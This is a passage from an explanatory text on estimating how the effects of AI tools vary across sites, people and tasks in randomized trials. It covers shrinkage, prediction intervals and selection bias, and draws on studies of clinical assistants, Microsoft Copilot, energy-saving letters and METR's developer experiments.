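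Nobody sees the true effects. Say each clinic has 25 clinicians, and the change in a clinician's daily writing time since before the trial has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Each clinic's estimate then has a standard error of 2 × 10/√25 = 4 minutes. The two kinds of variation add up as variances, so the estimates have a standard deviation of

√(τ² + SE²) = √(9 + 16) = 5 minutes

Estimated effects tend to vary more between sites than the true effects do. In this example, the assistant wastes time in about 2% of clinics, but about 12% of the estimates would show a loss. With twelve clinics, there is a 77% chance that at least one appears to lose time and a 24% chance that at least one actually does.

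Researchers can correct for this by pulling each estimate toward the mean, which is called shrinkage:

shrunken estimate = θ + w × (θ̂_s − θ), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

In the example w is 9/25 = 0.36, so each clinic keeps 36% of its distance from the mean.

| Clinic's own estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|
| saves 14 minutes | saves 8.9 minutes |
| saves 6 minutes | saves 6 minutes |
| loses 2 minutes | saves 3.1 minutes |

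The first row shows roughly what the best-looking of twelve clinics would report. Visitors sent there to copy its methods would be studying a clinic that is probably better than average, but by 3 minutes, not 8. At the clinic in the last row, there is only about a 10% chance that the assistant actually wastes time, so the manager shouldn't cancel it on this evidence.

Shrinkage has two drawbacks. The shrunken estimates vary too little, so a chart of them understates how much clinics differ. Here their standard deviation is 1.8 minutes, while the true one is 3 minutes. The method also assumes researchers know nothing beforehand that sets a clinic apart. If one clinic had an older version of the assistant, pulling its result toward the others would hide a real difference.

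### What a new site should expect

The confidence interval for θ describes the average site. With twelve clinics, the standard error of the mean is 5/√12 = 1.4 minutes, and the interval runs from 3.2 to 8.8 minutes saved. A clinic that wasn't in the trial needs a prediction interval, which also allows for how far a single site may lie from the mean:

θ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE(θ)²)

This gives a range from a loss of 0.5 minutes to a saving of 12.5. Because τ is an estimate, statisticians often replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier (2.23 for twelve sites), which widens the range to between −1.4 and 13.4. Adding sites would narrow the confidence interval toward a point, but the prediction interval could never become narrower than 6 ± 5.9, because the true effect differs between clinics.

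All of this depends on τ, which is hard to estimate precisely from a few sites. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for τ in two hypothetical cases. In the first, the site estimates have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. In the second, researchers know each site's effect exactly, and the effects have a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

| Number of sites | Interval for τ, 25 clinicians per site | Interval for τ, each site's effect known exactly |
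|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 13.8 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 12 | 0 to 7.5 | 2.1 to 5.1 |
| 66 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.6 to 3.6 |

With twelve clinics, the data fit both an assistant that works equally well everywhere and one that would waste time in a fifth of clinics. Enrolling more clinicians per clinic would help, but the last column shows that even unlimited clinicians in each of five clinics would leave τ uncertain by a factor of nearly five.

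### Sixteen clinics in Nairobi

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult randomized clinical officers within 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimated each clinic's effect on treatment failure with a model like the one above, using the logarithm of the odds ratio because it turns multiplicative effects into additive ones. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.12). They estimated τ at 0.22 and called the variation between clinics low, but the interval for τ ran from 0.01 to 0.67.

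The average odds ratio of 0.76 has a logarithm of −0.27. At τ = 0.22, about 95% of clinics have log odds ratios within −0.27 ± 1.96 × 0.22, which corresponds to odds ratios between 0.49 and 1.17. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the interval for τ, treating the average of 0.76 as exact.

| τ | Odds ratios of 95% of clinics | Share of clinics where the assistant raises the odds of failure |
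|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 to 0.78 | almost none |
| 0.22 | 0.49 to 1.17 | 11% |
| 0.67 | 0.20 to 2.8 | 34% |

For a clinic where treatment fails for 2% of patients, the effect ranges from 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 3 more in the middle row, and from 16 fewer to 34 more in the bottom row. The best estimate of the variation between clinics is low, but the results are compatible both with an assistant that works almost identically in every clinic and with one that does harm in a third of them.

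A prediction interval for a seventeenth clinic also has to include the uncertainty in the average. The interval for the average, 0.50 to 1.12, implies a standard error of about 0.21 on the log scale. Combined with τ = 0.22, this gives a prediction interval for the odds ratio of about 0.42 to 1.37.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the assistant, but this is weak evidence that the clinics agreed, because the estimates are shrunken and each clinic had little data of its own. The trial recorded 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. With six in each arm, the standard error of a clinic's log odds ratio would be at least √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.58. At τ = 0.22, the weight w on a clinic's own data is then about 0.13, so a clinic whose own data gave an odds ratio of 1.5 would have a shrunken estimate of about 0.83. Most clinics' estimates would therefore favor the assistant almost regardless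 of their own data.

The Kawangware clinic is the extreme case, with 24 control patients. At a 2% failure rate, there is about a 60% chance that treatment failed for none of them, so the estimate for this clinic must come almost entirely from the other clinics' data.

With so little information, the result also depends on the Bayesian model's prior distribution for τ, which describes the values the researchers considered plausible before seeing the data. Agweyu and colleagues reasonably chose weakly informative priors. But with an ordinary prior of this kind, the interval for τ never quite reaches zero, so its lower limit of 0.01 isn't evidence that clinics differ.

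All 16 clinics belong to Penda Health and share its record system, clinical audits and performance feedback. Clinics under different managers would probably differ more, so even a precise estimate of τ from this trial would be a poor guide to how the assistant's effect varies between health systems.

### Copilot in 66 firms

The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment, whose findings about teams appear in the previous section, is the largest multi-site trial of an LLM assistant at work and gives a clearer picture of why sites differ. Each of its 66 firms assigned licenses at random among its own workers. When Copilot was new, a firm could buy at most 300 licenses. Microsoft recruited large firms that agreed to assign at least 50 of theirs at random among at least twice as many workers, and to keep those assignments for six months. One firm contributed only 68 of the 7,137 workers, while some contributed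 more than 500.

In their May 2025 paper, Dillon and colleagues report that over 90% of workers with a license tried Copilot at least once, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75% of weeks. All the firms were large companies that had volunteered to be early adopters.

The researchers then asked which facts about a worker best predicted use. Industry alone accounted for 4.5% of the variation, the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents for 11.8%, and the firm for 25.6%. About 2 points of the firm figure would appear even if firms made no difference, since 66 averages always fit some noise, but that hardly changes the comparison. The remaining 24% implies that firms' average use has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

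A firm's industry and type of work explain less than half of the differences between firms. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training and management practices explain much of the rest. This is plausible, but it is a guess because they had no data on either.

### Variation in use and variation in effect

Being assigned a Copilot license reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week (standard error 0.19), from an average of 11.7. For regular users (those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks), the estimated reduction is 3.6 hours.

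The 3.6-hour saving is a complier effect, calculated on the assumption that Copilot had no effect on anyone who used it in fewer than half the weeks. The median worker with a license used it in 39% of weeks, so more than half of licensed workers fell below that threshold. If these occasional users also saved some time, the calculation wrongly attributes their savings to regular users, and 3.6 hours is too high. Spreading the saving over everyone who ever opened Copilot gives about 1.4 hours each.

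At a firm, the effect of a license is roughly the share of workers who become regular users because of it, multiplied by what regular use saves each of them. Firms can differ in either number, as these three invented firms do.

| Firm | Workers who become regular users | Hours saved by each | Hours saved per license |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| B | 10% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 70% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

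Licenses bring B and C the same small benefit, but for different reasons. B might gain a lot from training, or from moving its licenses to people who would use them. C already has regular users and should probably look for another tool. Reporting only the intention-to-treat effect at each site would hide this difference.

The first number, use, varied widely across the 66 firms, but that isn't evidence about the second. The paper doesn't report effects for each firm. If savings on email were proportional to use, the variation in use alone would produce a τ of about 0.5 hours (1.3 × 15/41), and 95% of firms would save between 0.4 and 2.2 hours per license.

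The published standard error gives a rough upper limit on τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across firms. Because it allows for differences between firms, a standard error of 0.19 hours across 66 firms implies that the firms' estimated effects have a standard deviation of at most about 0.19 × √66 = 1.5 hours. Part of that spread is noise within firms, so τ for email is probably between a fraction of an hour and 1.5 hours. If τ were near 1.5 hours, some firms would save no time.

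### Meetings that got longer and shorter

An earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), includes some effects by firm. It covers the first 56 firms and over 6,000 workers. On average, a license added 2.4 minutes of meetings a week (standard error 1.3). But six firms had statistically significant increases, with a pooled estimate of 26 minutes a week, and six others had statistically significant decreases, with a pooled estimate of 25 minutes.

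The researchers sorted the firms by their results, and a firm was more likely to end up in either group if chance pushed its estimate in the same direction as its true effect. The results therefore don't show that Copilot adds 26 minutes in one kind of firm and removes 25 in another.

Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain these results. If Copilot had no effect on meetings at any firm, about 3 of the 56 firms would show a significant change by chance, but about 12 did. As a rough calculation, if the firms are of similar size, each firm's estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 × √56 ≈ 10 minutes, and 12 significant results fit a τ of about 12 minutes. In that case w is about 0.6, and the true average changes in the two groups are closer to +16 and −15 minutes than to +26 and −25. If the true standard errors are larger than reported, τ would be smaller.

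How much time a firm spent in meetings before Copilot did not predict well whether that time then rose or fell. The researchers suspect that other features of the organization explain the difference. Copilot can summarize a meeting for people who skip it, which reduces their time in meetings, but it can also make meetings so useful that teams hold more of them. One customer told the researchers that colleagues who used to take turns writing a document now met to discuss it and had Copilot draft it from the transcript.

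The effect on email looks much more uniform. In the earlier report, a license cut the time spent reading messages by 11 minutes a week in telecommunications, 7 in professional services, 13 in banking and finance, and 10 in construction and manufacturing. With standard errors of 3 to 4 minutes, chance alone would typically produce larger differences. The same tool in the same firms can therefore have a fairly steady effect on one outcome and a variable effect on another, so researchers have to estimate τ separately for each outcome.

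The two papers also measured time spent on email differently. The first counted only time spent reading messages and found an average saving of 12 minutes a week. The second counted whole blocks of email activity, including gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages, and found an average saving of 1.3 hours a week. A firm comparing its own logs with either figure would need to know which method produced it.

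### Three companies and one coding assistant

Many multi-site estimates rest on far fewer than 66 sites. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

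Pooling the experiments was worthwhile because each was too noisy to be informative alone. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that results varied across experiments. Some of that variation must be noise, but three companies are too few to estimate how much. Even if the researchers knew the effect at each company exactly, the 95% interval for τ, the standard deviation of true effects across companies, would run from about half the observed standard deviation to six times it.

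For the same reason, the three experiments can't support a useful prediction for a fourth company. With three sites, the cautious version of the prediction interval uses a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96. Even if τ were zero, the interval would run from a loss of more than 100% to a gain of more than 150%, which is absurd. The formula works poorly with so few sites, and a planner would do better to choose a plausible range for τ from similar trials and see how the prediction changes across it.

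The companies also designed and ran the experiments themselves, as MIT Sloan reports, and the researchers analyzed the data afterward. Companies that plan separately are unlikely to choose the same start dates, training or kinds of developer, so some of the variation between the three results may come from how each company ran its trial. Planners who want to estimate τ should give every site the same protocol to remove at least this source of difference.

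### Seven uses of AI at one retailer

Another study that looks multi-site took place at a single firm. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analyzed seven randomized experiments run at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. Each experiment added generative AI to a different part of the business, with samples ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions of customers or products.

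The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the seven. The effects on sales ranged from nothing detectable to a gain of 16.3%:

- A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%.
- Better interpretation of search queries, and AI-written product descriptions, each raised sales by about 2–3%.
- AI-written titles for Google advertisements had no detectable effect.

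The other two experiments used different outcomes, so their results can't be compared directly with the sales effects. AI help in contesting payment disputes raised the success rate by 15%, and translation of live chats raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2%.

With samples this large, most of the difference between 2% and 16% is real. But it doesn't measure how much effects vary between sites (τ), because all seven experiments ran at one site and each tested a different treatment. The comparison groups also differed. Customers in the chatbot's control group had no live help before buying, so the AI replaced nothing. The control group for search already had a machine-learning system, and in most of the other experiments people had been doing the work. Fang and colleagues attribute the range of effects to how much the AI added to what was there before.

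That explanation is plausible and matches the clinician in the second section, whose saving depended on what she would otherwise use. But the retailer didn't randomize what the AI replaced, and a chatbot also differs from a search engine in what it does and when customers encounter it. Managers chose the seven uses because they looked promising and feasible, so the range probably overstates what the firm would gain from adding AI to an arbitrary part of its business.

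### Who gains most

A moderator is a characteristic of a person or site that the size of the effect varies with. The most studied moderator is how well people performed before they got the tool, and the results conflict.

At the software company whose customer-support rollout was described earlier, the less skilled and less experienced workers gained most. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on similar work at Alibaba, with agents who answer customers' questions about refunds, returns and deliveries on its shopping platform, Taobao. The company randomly chose which agents got an assistant that diagnosed the problem and suggested a reply. On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and received better ratings, but their customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

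Ni and colleagues then divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. The lower-rated agents improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell, and more customers returned with the same problem. Agents picked for unusually high ratings tend to slip back toward the average, but this happens in both arms, so it can't explain a gap between top agents with and without the assistant. Agents handle several chats at once, and the researchers' records show that top performers spent longer away from each conversation and took longer to reply when they used the assistant, which may explain the decline.

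Small-business owners in Kenya showed the opposite pattern. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half of 640 owners a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the other half ordinary business-training guides. The average effect on an index of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Owners whose businesses had been above the median improved by about 15%, and those below it did about 8% worse.

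The gap between the two halves was 0.27 standard deviations. Its standard error is about twice that of the overall effect, because each half contains only half the people and the gap combines the errors of both. The interval above implies a standard error of about 0.056 for the average and 0.11 for the gap, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, which makes the evidence fairly good. The split also shows how a tool can have almost no average effect and still matter to most of the people who get it.

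The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can lose money. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business, such as using another source of power during blackouts.

Differences in the task may reconcile the three studies. In a support chat, the assistant supplies answers that experienced agents already know, so beginners gain most. A business owner gets many suggestions and has to judge which are any good, so owners with better judgment gain more. *AI and jobs* also finds that skill and patterns of use shape the results in field experiments with complex tasks. The support-chat explanation would account for smaller gains among experts, but in the Alibaba study the top agents got worse, which Ni and colleagues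 attribute to how the work was organized.

This interpretation rests on only three settings, which also differ in many other ways. A "low performer" at Alibaba was an agent with poor customer ratings, while in Kenya it was a business owner with below-median revenue and profit. The outcomes, AI models and control groups differed too. Any of these differences could explain why the gradients point in different directions.

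### Why a moderator is not randomized

Because a trial randomizes the tool, it compares users and non-users fairly within each group of people. Alibaba's top agents really did do worse with the assistant than similar agents without it. But nobody randomized who became a top agent, so top agents may differ from the rest in workload or in the customers they attract, and either difference could explain why the assistant is unhelpful to them.

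A related mistake is to conclude that an effect differs between two groups because it is statistically significant in only one of them. In the early Copilot report, time spent per email fell by 5% for workers without management duties, which was significant, and by 3% for managers, which wasn't. Each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, so the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.8, and there is no evidence that the groups differ on this measure. There is evidence of a difference in reply times, which fell by 44 minutes for the first group and rose by 6 for managers, a difference of 50 minutes with a standard error of about 20.

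Comparisons between sites are weaker still, because sites differ in many ways at once. Suppose firms that trained their staff to use Copilot saved more time than firms that didn't. The training firms may also have had more enthusiastic managers or staff with more email to save time on, and randomizing licenses within each firm doesn't balance those factors between firms. A trial with 66 sites has only 66 observations for comparing sites, however many workers it enrolls. Researchers who test 20 irrelevant characteristics of firms at the 5% significance level will on average find one that seems to matter.

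A pattern across sites can be the reverse of the pattern within them. In this invented example, the tool's benefit is measured in extra tasks per week.

| Firm | Share of novices | Effect on novices | Effect on veterans | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20% | +10 | +6 | +6.8 |
| E | 80% | +5 | +1 | +4.2 |

In both firms, novices gain 4 more tasks than veterans. But the firm with more novices gains less overall, perhaps because it has high staff turnover and nobody to show people how the tool works. A researcher with only the two firms' averages would wrongly conclude that the tool helps experienced staff more. Researchers with data on individuals can avoid this mistake by comparing workers only with colleagues at the same site.

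To learn whether a moderator causes the difference in effects between sites, planners have to randomize it. Training is an obvious candidate, but randomizing it across the 66 Copilot firms would have been a weak test. If the firms' estimated effects on email had a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, comparing 33 firms that got training with 33 that didn't would detect only changes of about 1 hour or more, nearly as large as the average saving. Randomizing training among workers with licenses at the same firm would remove differences between firms from the comparison and detect a much smaller change, but trained workers might pass on what they learned to the others.

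## Which sites, people and tasks end up in a trial

A trial covers the sites that agree to host it, the people there who agree to take part, and the tasks they bring to it. Selection into a trial occurs when any of these choices is related to how much the tool helps. Randomly assigning the tool doesn't remove this selection, because the assignment happens after these choices are made.

Suppose ten clinics of equal size could use a note-writing assistant, and four volunteer for a trial. The assistant saves 10 minutes a day at the four volunteers and would save 2 at the other six. A randomized trial in the four clinics correctly estimates 10 minutes for them, but the average over all ten is 5.2. If p is the share of the population that takes part,

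trial effect − population effect = (1 − p) × (effect on those in the trial − effect on those outside it)

which here is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 minutes.

Which tasks enter a trial can hide a benefit in the same way. Say a software developer has ten jobs next month. Six take 3 hours each with or without AI, and the other four each take 10 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the first six to a trial, the estimated effect is zero. Over all ten jobs, AI would cut her time from 58 hours to 26.

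The direction of the error depends largely on what people have to agree to. Those who expect the most from a tool tend to join a trial if it gives them access they couldn't otherwise have, and tend to stay away if they already use the tool and may have to give it up.

### The first ten of 111 energy trials

The best evidence on site selection comes from trials of letters about saving electricity. The company Opower mails households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggests ways to save. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomized trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households at 58 American utilities. He used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101.

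The letters cut electricity use by 1.26% on average at the later sites, but the predictions from the ten sites were 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points too high, depending on how Allcott adjusted for differences between households. In a nationwide program, that error would overstate first-year savings by $560–920 million. The site-by-site predictions were also uncorrelated with the actual results. Prediction should have been easy here, because the ten sites had 508,000 households spread around the country, the letter was nearly the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year.

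Allcott found several reasons why the early sites did better:

- Utilities often started with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save. When a utility expanded the program, each new site saved on average 0.09 points less than the one before.
- Areas with richer and more environmentalist customers adopted the letters sooner and also responded to them more.
- Investor-owned utilities mostly joined later, after early results looked good and conservation rules had tightened. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company.

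Little of the selection between utilities was deliberate, since neither Opower nor its early partners knew where the letters would work best. The utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in the letters' effect from earlier to later sites, so most of the selection came from something else.

Adding sites did not quickly correct the early overestimate. Each of the first 11 sites saved at least 1.34%, but 67 of the next 100 saved less than that. The first ten sites averaged about 1.7%, roughly 0.4 percentage points above the 1.31% average for all 111. Given how much the site estimates varied, the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically have differed from the overall average by only about 0.14 points.

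### Who volunteers for an AI trial

Allcott found that American hospitals that had hosted a clinical trial were larger and more urban than those that never had, owned more advanced technology, and had lower death rates from heart attacks and pneumonia. In the 1990s, two trials of an operation on the neck artery admitted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterward, although death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials.

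Similar mechanisms plausibly apply to AI. A clinic whose doctors are enthusiastic about a tool is more likely to volunteer, and its doctors will probably use the tool more. The 66 Copilot firms had all volunteered as early adopters. Managers may also give the first licenses to the people with the most to gain, such as doctors who spend their evenings on notes, much as utilities started with their heaviest users. A trial also needs good records and technical staff who can switch a tool on for half the doctors, and the same staff probably make the tool work better. All of this would make early trials overestimate how much the tool helps elsewhere.

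Other mechanisms work in the opposite direction. An innovative firm may already have several AI products, leaving less for a new one to add. Later sites may also gain more because vendors have improved the model, whereas Opower's letter hardly changed. An AI tool's effects could therefore stay flat from earlier to later sites even if the later sites are less enthusiastic. These are predictions, because nobody seems to have evaluated one AI tool at enough sites to repeat Allcott's test.

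### Developers who would not work without AI

The selection of people and tasks disrupted experiments by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools and more developers, who worked on over 800 tasks.

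| Experiment | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first experiment | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal and think the real speed-up is probably larger. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The lower pay probably made refusals more common, but METR cut it for everyone at once, so the data can't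 show by how much.

METR's argument assumes that people who expect large gains from AI get them. The first experiment casts doubt on this, because developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested the assumption with METR's published data. AI cut task time by 12% where developers had predicted saving at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. Expectations seem to predict gains, but only weakly. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference.

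TFD also made a rough correction, estimating that if half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the top end of those observed, the overall speed-up would be about 20%, compared with 6% in the data. Half is probably too many, because the 30–50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks. But a smaller share still matters if AI helps a lot with those tasks. If a quarter of all tasks were missing and AI would have halved the time they took, the average saving would be 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 50% = 17%.

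### Tasks that go missing after the lottery

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem than withholding tasks from the trial, because it also distorts the comparison within the trial.

Suppose four tasks would take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours by hand, and AI halves each time. The tasks average 4 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer abandons the 10-hour task when AI is not allowed, the finished tasks average 2 hours in both arms and the measured benefit disappears.

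METR also had trouble timing developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and some developers said the quality of their work differed between the arms. These problems may not all bias the estimate in the same direction, so it is reasonable, but not certain, to treat the late-2025 figures as a lower bound.

### Which list of tasks

The effect also depends on when people choose their tasks, even if they submit all of them. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. When AI doubles her coding speed, she writes four documents and eight pieces of code.

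- Her old tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 33%.
- Her new tasks take 8 hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a speed-up of 50%.

Under simplifying assumptions, including that a developer divides her time well, AI raises the value of her work by more than it speeds up the tasks she would do without it, and by less than it speeds up the tasks she chooses with it. The gap between the two speed-ups grows quickly as AI gets better. In an example where AI makes coding five times as fast, the speed-up is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while the value of her work rises by 124%. A developer who has AI every day may submit tasks to a trial that she would never have considered without it, which raises the measured speed-up. If she holds back the tasks AI does best, the measured speed-up falls.

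### What METR has tried since

METR (2026) proposed six other ways to measure AI's effect on developers. Each avoids some of the selection but has its own weakness.

| Approach | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI | High cost, and little time for habits to form |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers refuse, and estimates are less precise |
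| Giving everyone the same fixed task | Developers can't choose the task | The task may not resemble their work |
| Records such as code changes and AI transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | No randomized comparison |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, with many people | People misjudge their own gains |
| Testing AI agents alone | No human volunteers needed | Doesn't measure what people gain |

METR has since published work on most of these, but apparently no new trial that compares developers with and without AI on their own tasks. METR (2026) analyzed 349 responses to the questionnaire, which went to technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey has a selection problem too. METR's own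 staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first experiment had been about their own speed.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used code records to estimate how much AI had raised research output at the AI company Anthropic. Staff there were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that research output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to around 2 if AI writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Nobody had to give up AI for this calculation, but it relies on a model instead of the control group a trial would have.

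METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

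The closest thing to a replacement trial is a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

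Everyone in the pilot had AI, so people who refuse to work without it could take part, and nobody could hold back a task. But the pilot estimates the gain from one model over another on a single task. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, which a firm would need to know before buying its first AI tool.

### Recording refusals

Researchers can at least count the sites, people and tasks missing from a trial. They can keep a list of every site and person they approach, with basic facts about each and the reason for any refusal. Before developers choose which tasks to submit, researchers can ask them to list all their upcoming work and estimate how long each item would take with and without AI.

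Readers can use the counts to put limits on the error. In the example with ten clinics, four volunteered and saved 10 minutes. If the other six would have saved between 0 and 10 minutes, the average for all ten is between 4 and 10. That range is wide, but leaving out the refusals makes the result look more precise than it is.

Planners can also randomize the payment for taking part. If METR had randomly offered the developers it invited either $50 or $150 an hour, it could have compared the effect of AI in the two groups. A larger speed-up among those offered $150 would be evidence that low pay had kept out people who gain more from AI.

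### Randomizing the offer

An employer can avoid most selection of people by randomizing the offer of a new tool among all its staff, instead of first asking who wants to join. Researchers then use records the employer already collects to compare everyone offered the tool with everyone else, which gives an intention-to-treat effect for the whole workforce. Opower's trials avoided selection in the same way, since utilities mailed letters to households without asking them to sign up.

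Many people already have AI, and an employer may not be able to take it away. Researchers can instead use an encouragement design, in which everyone may use the tool and only a push toward it, such as training or a reminder, is randomly assigned. Dividing the push's effect on outcomes by its effect on use gives the complier effect, which is the average effect on people who use the tool only because of the push. This holds only if the push affects outcomes solely through use of the tool, a condition called the exclusion restriction.

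A trial needs many more people when the push to use the AI has little effect on use. To detect a 0.2 standard deviation effect of using the AI with 80% power, a trial needs about 780 people if everyone follows their assignment. If the push raises the share of people who use the AI by g, expressed as a fraction, the trial needs 1/g² times as many.

| Use without the push | Use with the push | People needed |
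|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | about 780 |
| 10% | 60% | about 3,100 |
| 80% | 90% | about 78,000 |

In the last row, the compliers are the 10% of people who use AI only when encouraged. Developers who refuse to work without AI would use it in either arm, so an encouragement design can't measure its effect on them.

To learn about those developers, researchers would have to persuade some of them to stop using AI tools. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence and suggests actually taking away access for a month with some probability.

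A trial could build on that idea by asking each person for the smallest payment they would accept to go a month without AI, then drawing a payment at random for each of them. Anyone who asked for the drawn amount or less would receive the payment and go without AI. Two people who both asked for $2,000 would be comparable, because only chance would determine whether each of them lost AI. People who asked for more than the largest possible payment would still never lose access.

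### Choosing sites to match the target

At the level of sites, planners can choose whom to approach instead of waiting for volunteers. American education trials show why this matters. According to *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022), trials that recruit whichever schools are convenient favor larger, more urban and more disadvantaged schools and districts than the national average. The statistician Elizabeth Tipton developed a stratified method of site selection. For a chain of 400 clinics and a trial with 20 places, it works roughly like this:

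1. List every clinic in the target population.
2. Choose characteristics that probably affect how much the assistant helps and that are known for every clinic, such as its size, how long its notes are and what dictation software it uses.
3. Use a clustering program to sort the clinics into groups, or strata, of similar ones. Say this gives four strata of 160, 120, 80 and 40 clinics.
4. Divide the 20 places in proportion, giving 8, 6, 4 and 2.
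5. Within each stratum, rank the clinics by how close they are to its average, and approach them in that order. If one refuses, record the refusal and ask the next.

Another version draws clinics at random within each stratum. Stratifying reduces error only to the extent that the chosen characteristics predict the effect. In Allcott's data, stratifying on a single measure of income and environmentalism reduced the error of a random sample by only about 6.5% with fewer than 14 sites.

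Synthetic purposive sampling, a method by the political scientists Egami and Lee, chooses trial sites that can represent the ones left out. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that it picks sites and weights so that a weighted average of the trial sites resembles each site left out, with a penalty for relying on unusual sites. For example, a clinic with 30 clinicians that dictates 40% of its notes is halfway between one with 20 clinicians and 30% dictation and one with 40 clinicians and 50% dictation. If the last two were in the trial and saved 4 and 8 minutes, the predicted saving at the first would be 6 minutes. The method limits the average squared error of these predictions if the effect changes smoothly with the sites' characteristics.

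Such methods can do better than choosing sites at random. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, used data on mobile money in South Asia to compare ways of choosing sites. Policies based on random sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, were much less efficient than policies based on the best choice of sites. This is compatible with Allcott's results, which favor random sites over self-selected ones. But the best choice depends on a model of how effects vary between sites, and planners of an AI trial will usually have little data to build one.

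### Sites still have to agree

Sites can refuse to take part, however they are chosen. Researchers evaluating a large American job-training program in the 1980s originally planned to choose sites at random within 20 strata, defined by size, region and program quality. They approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed.

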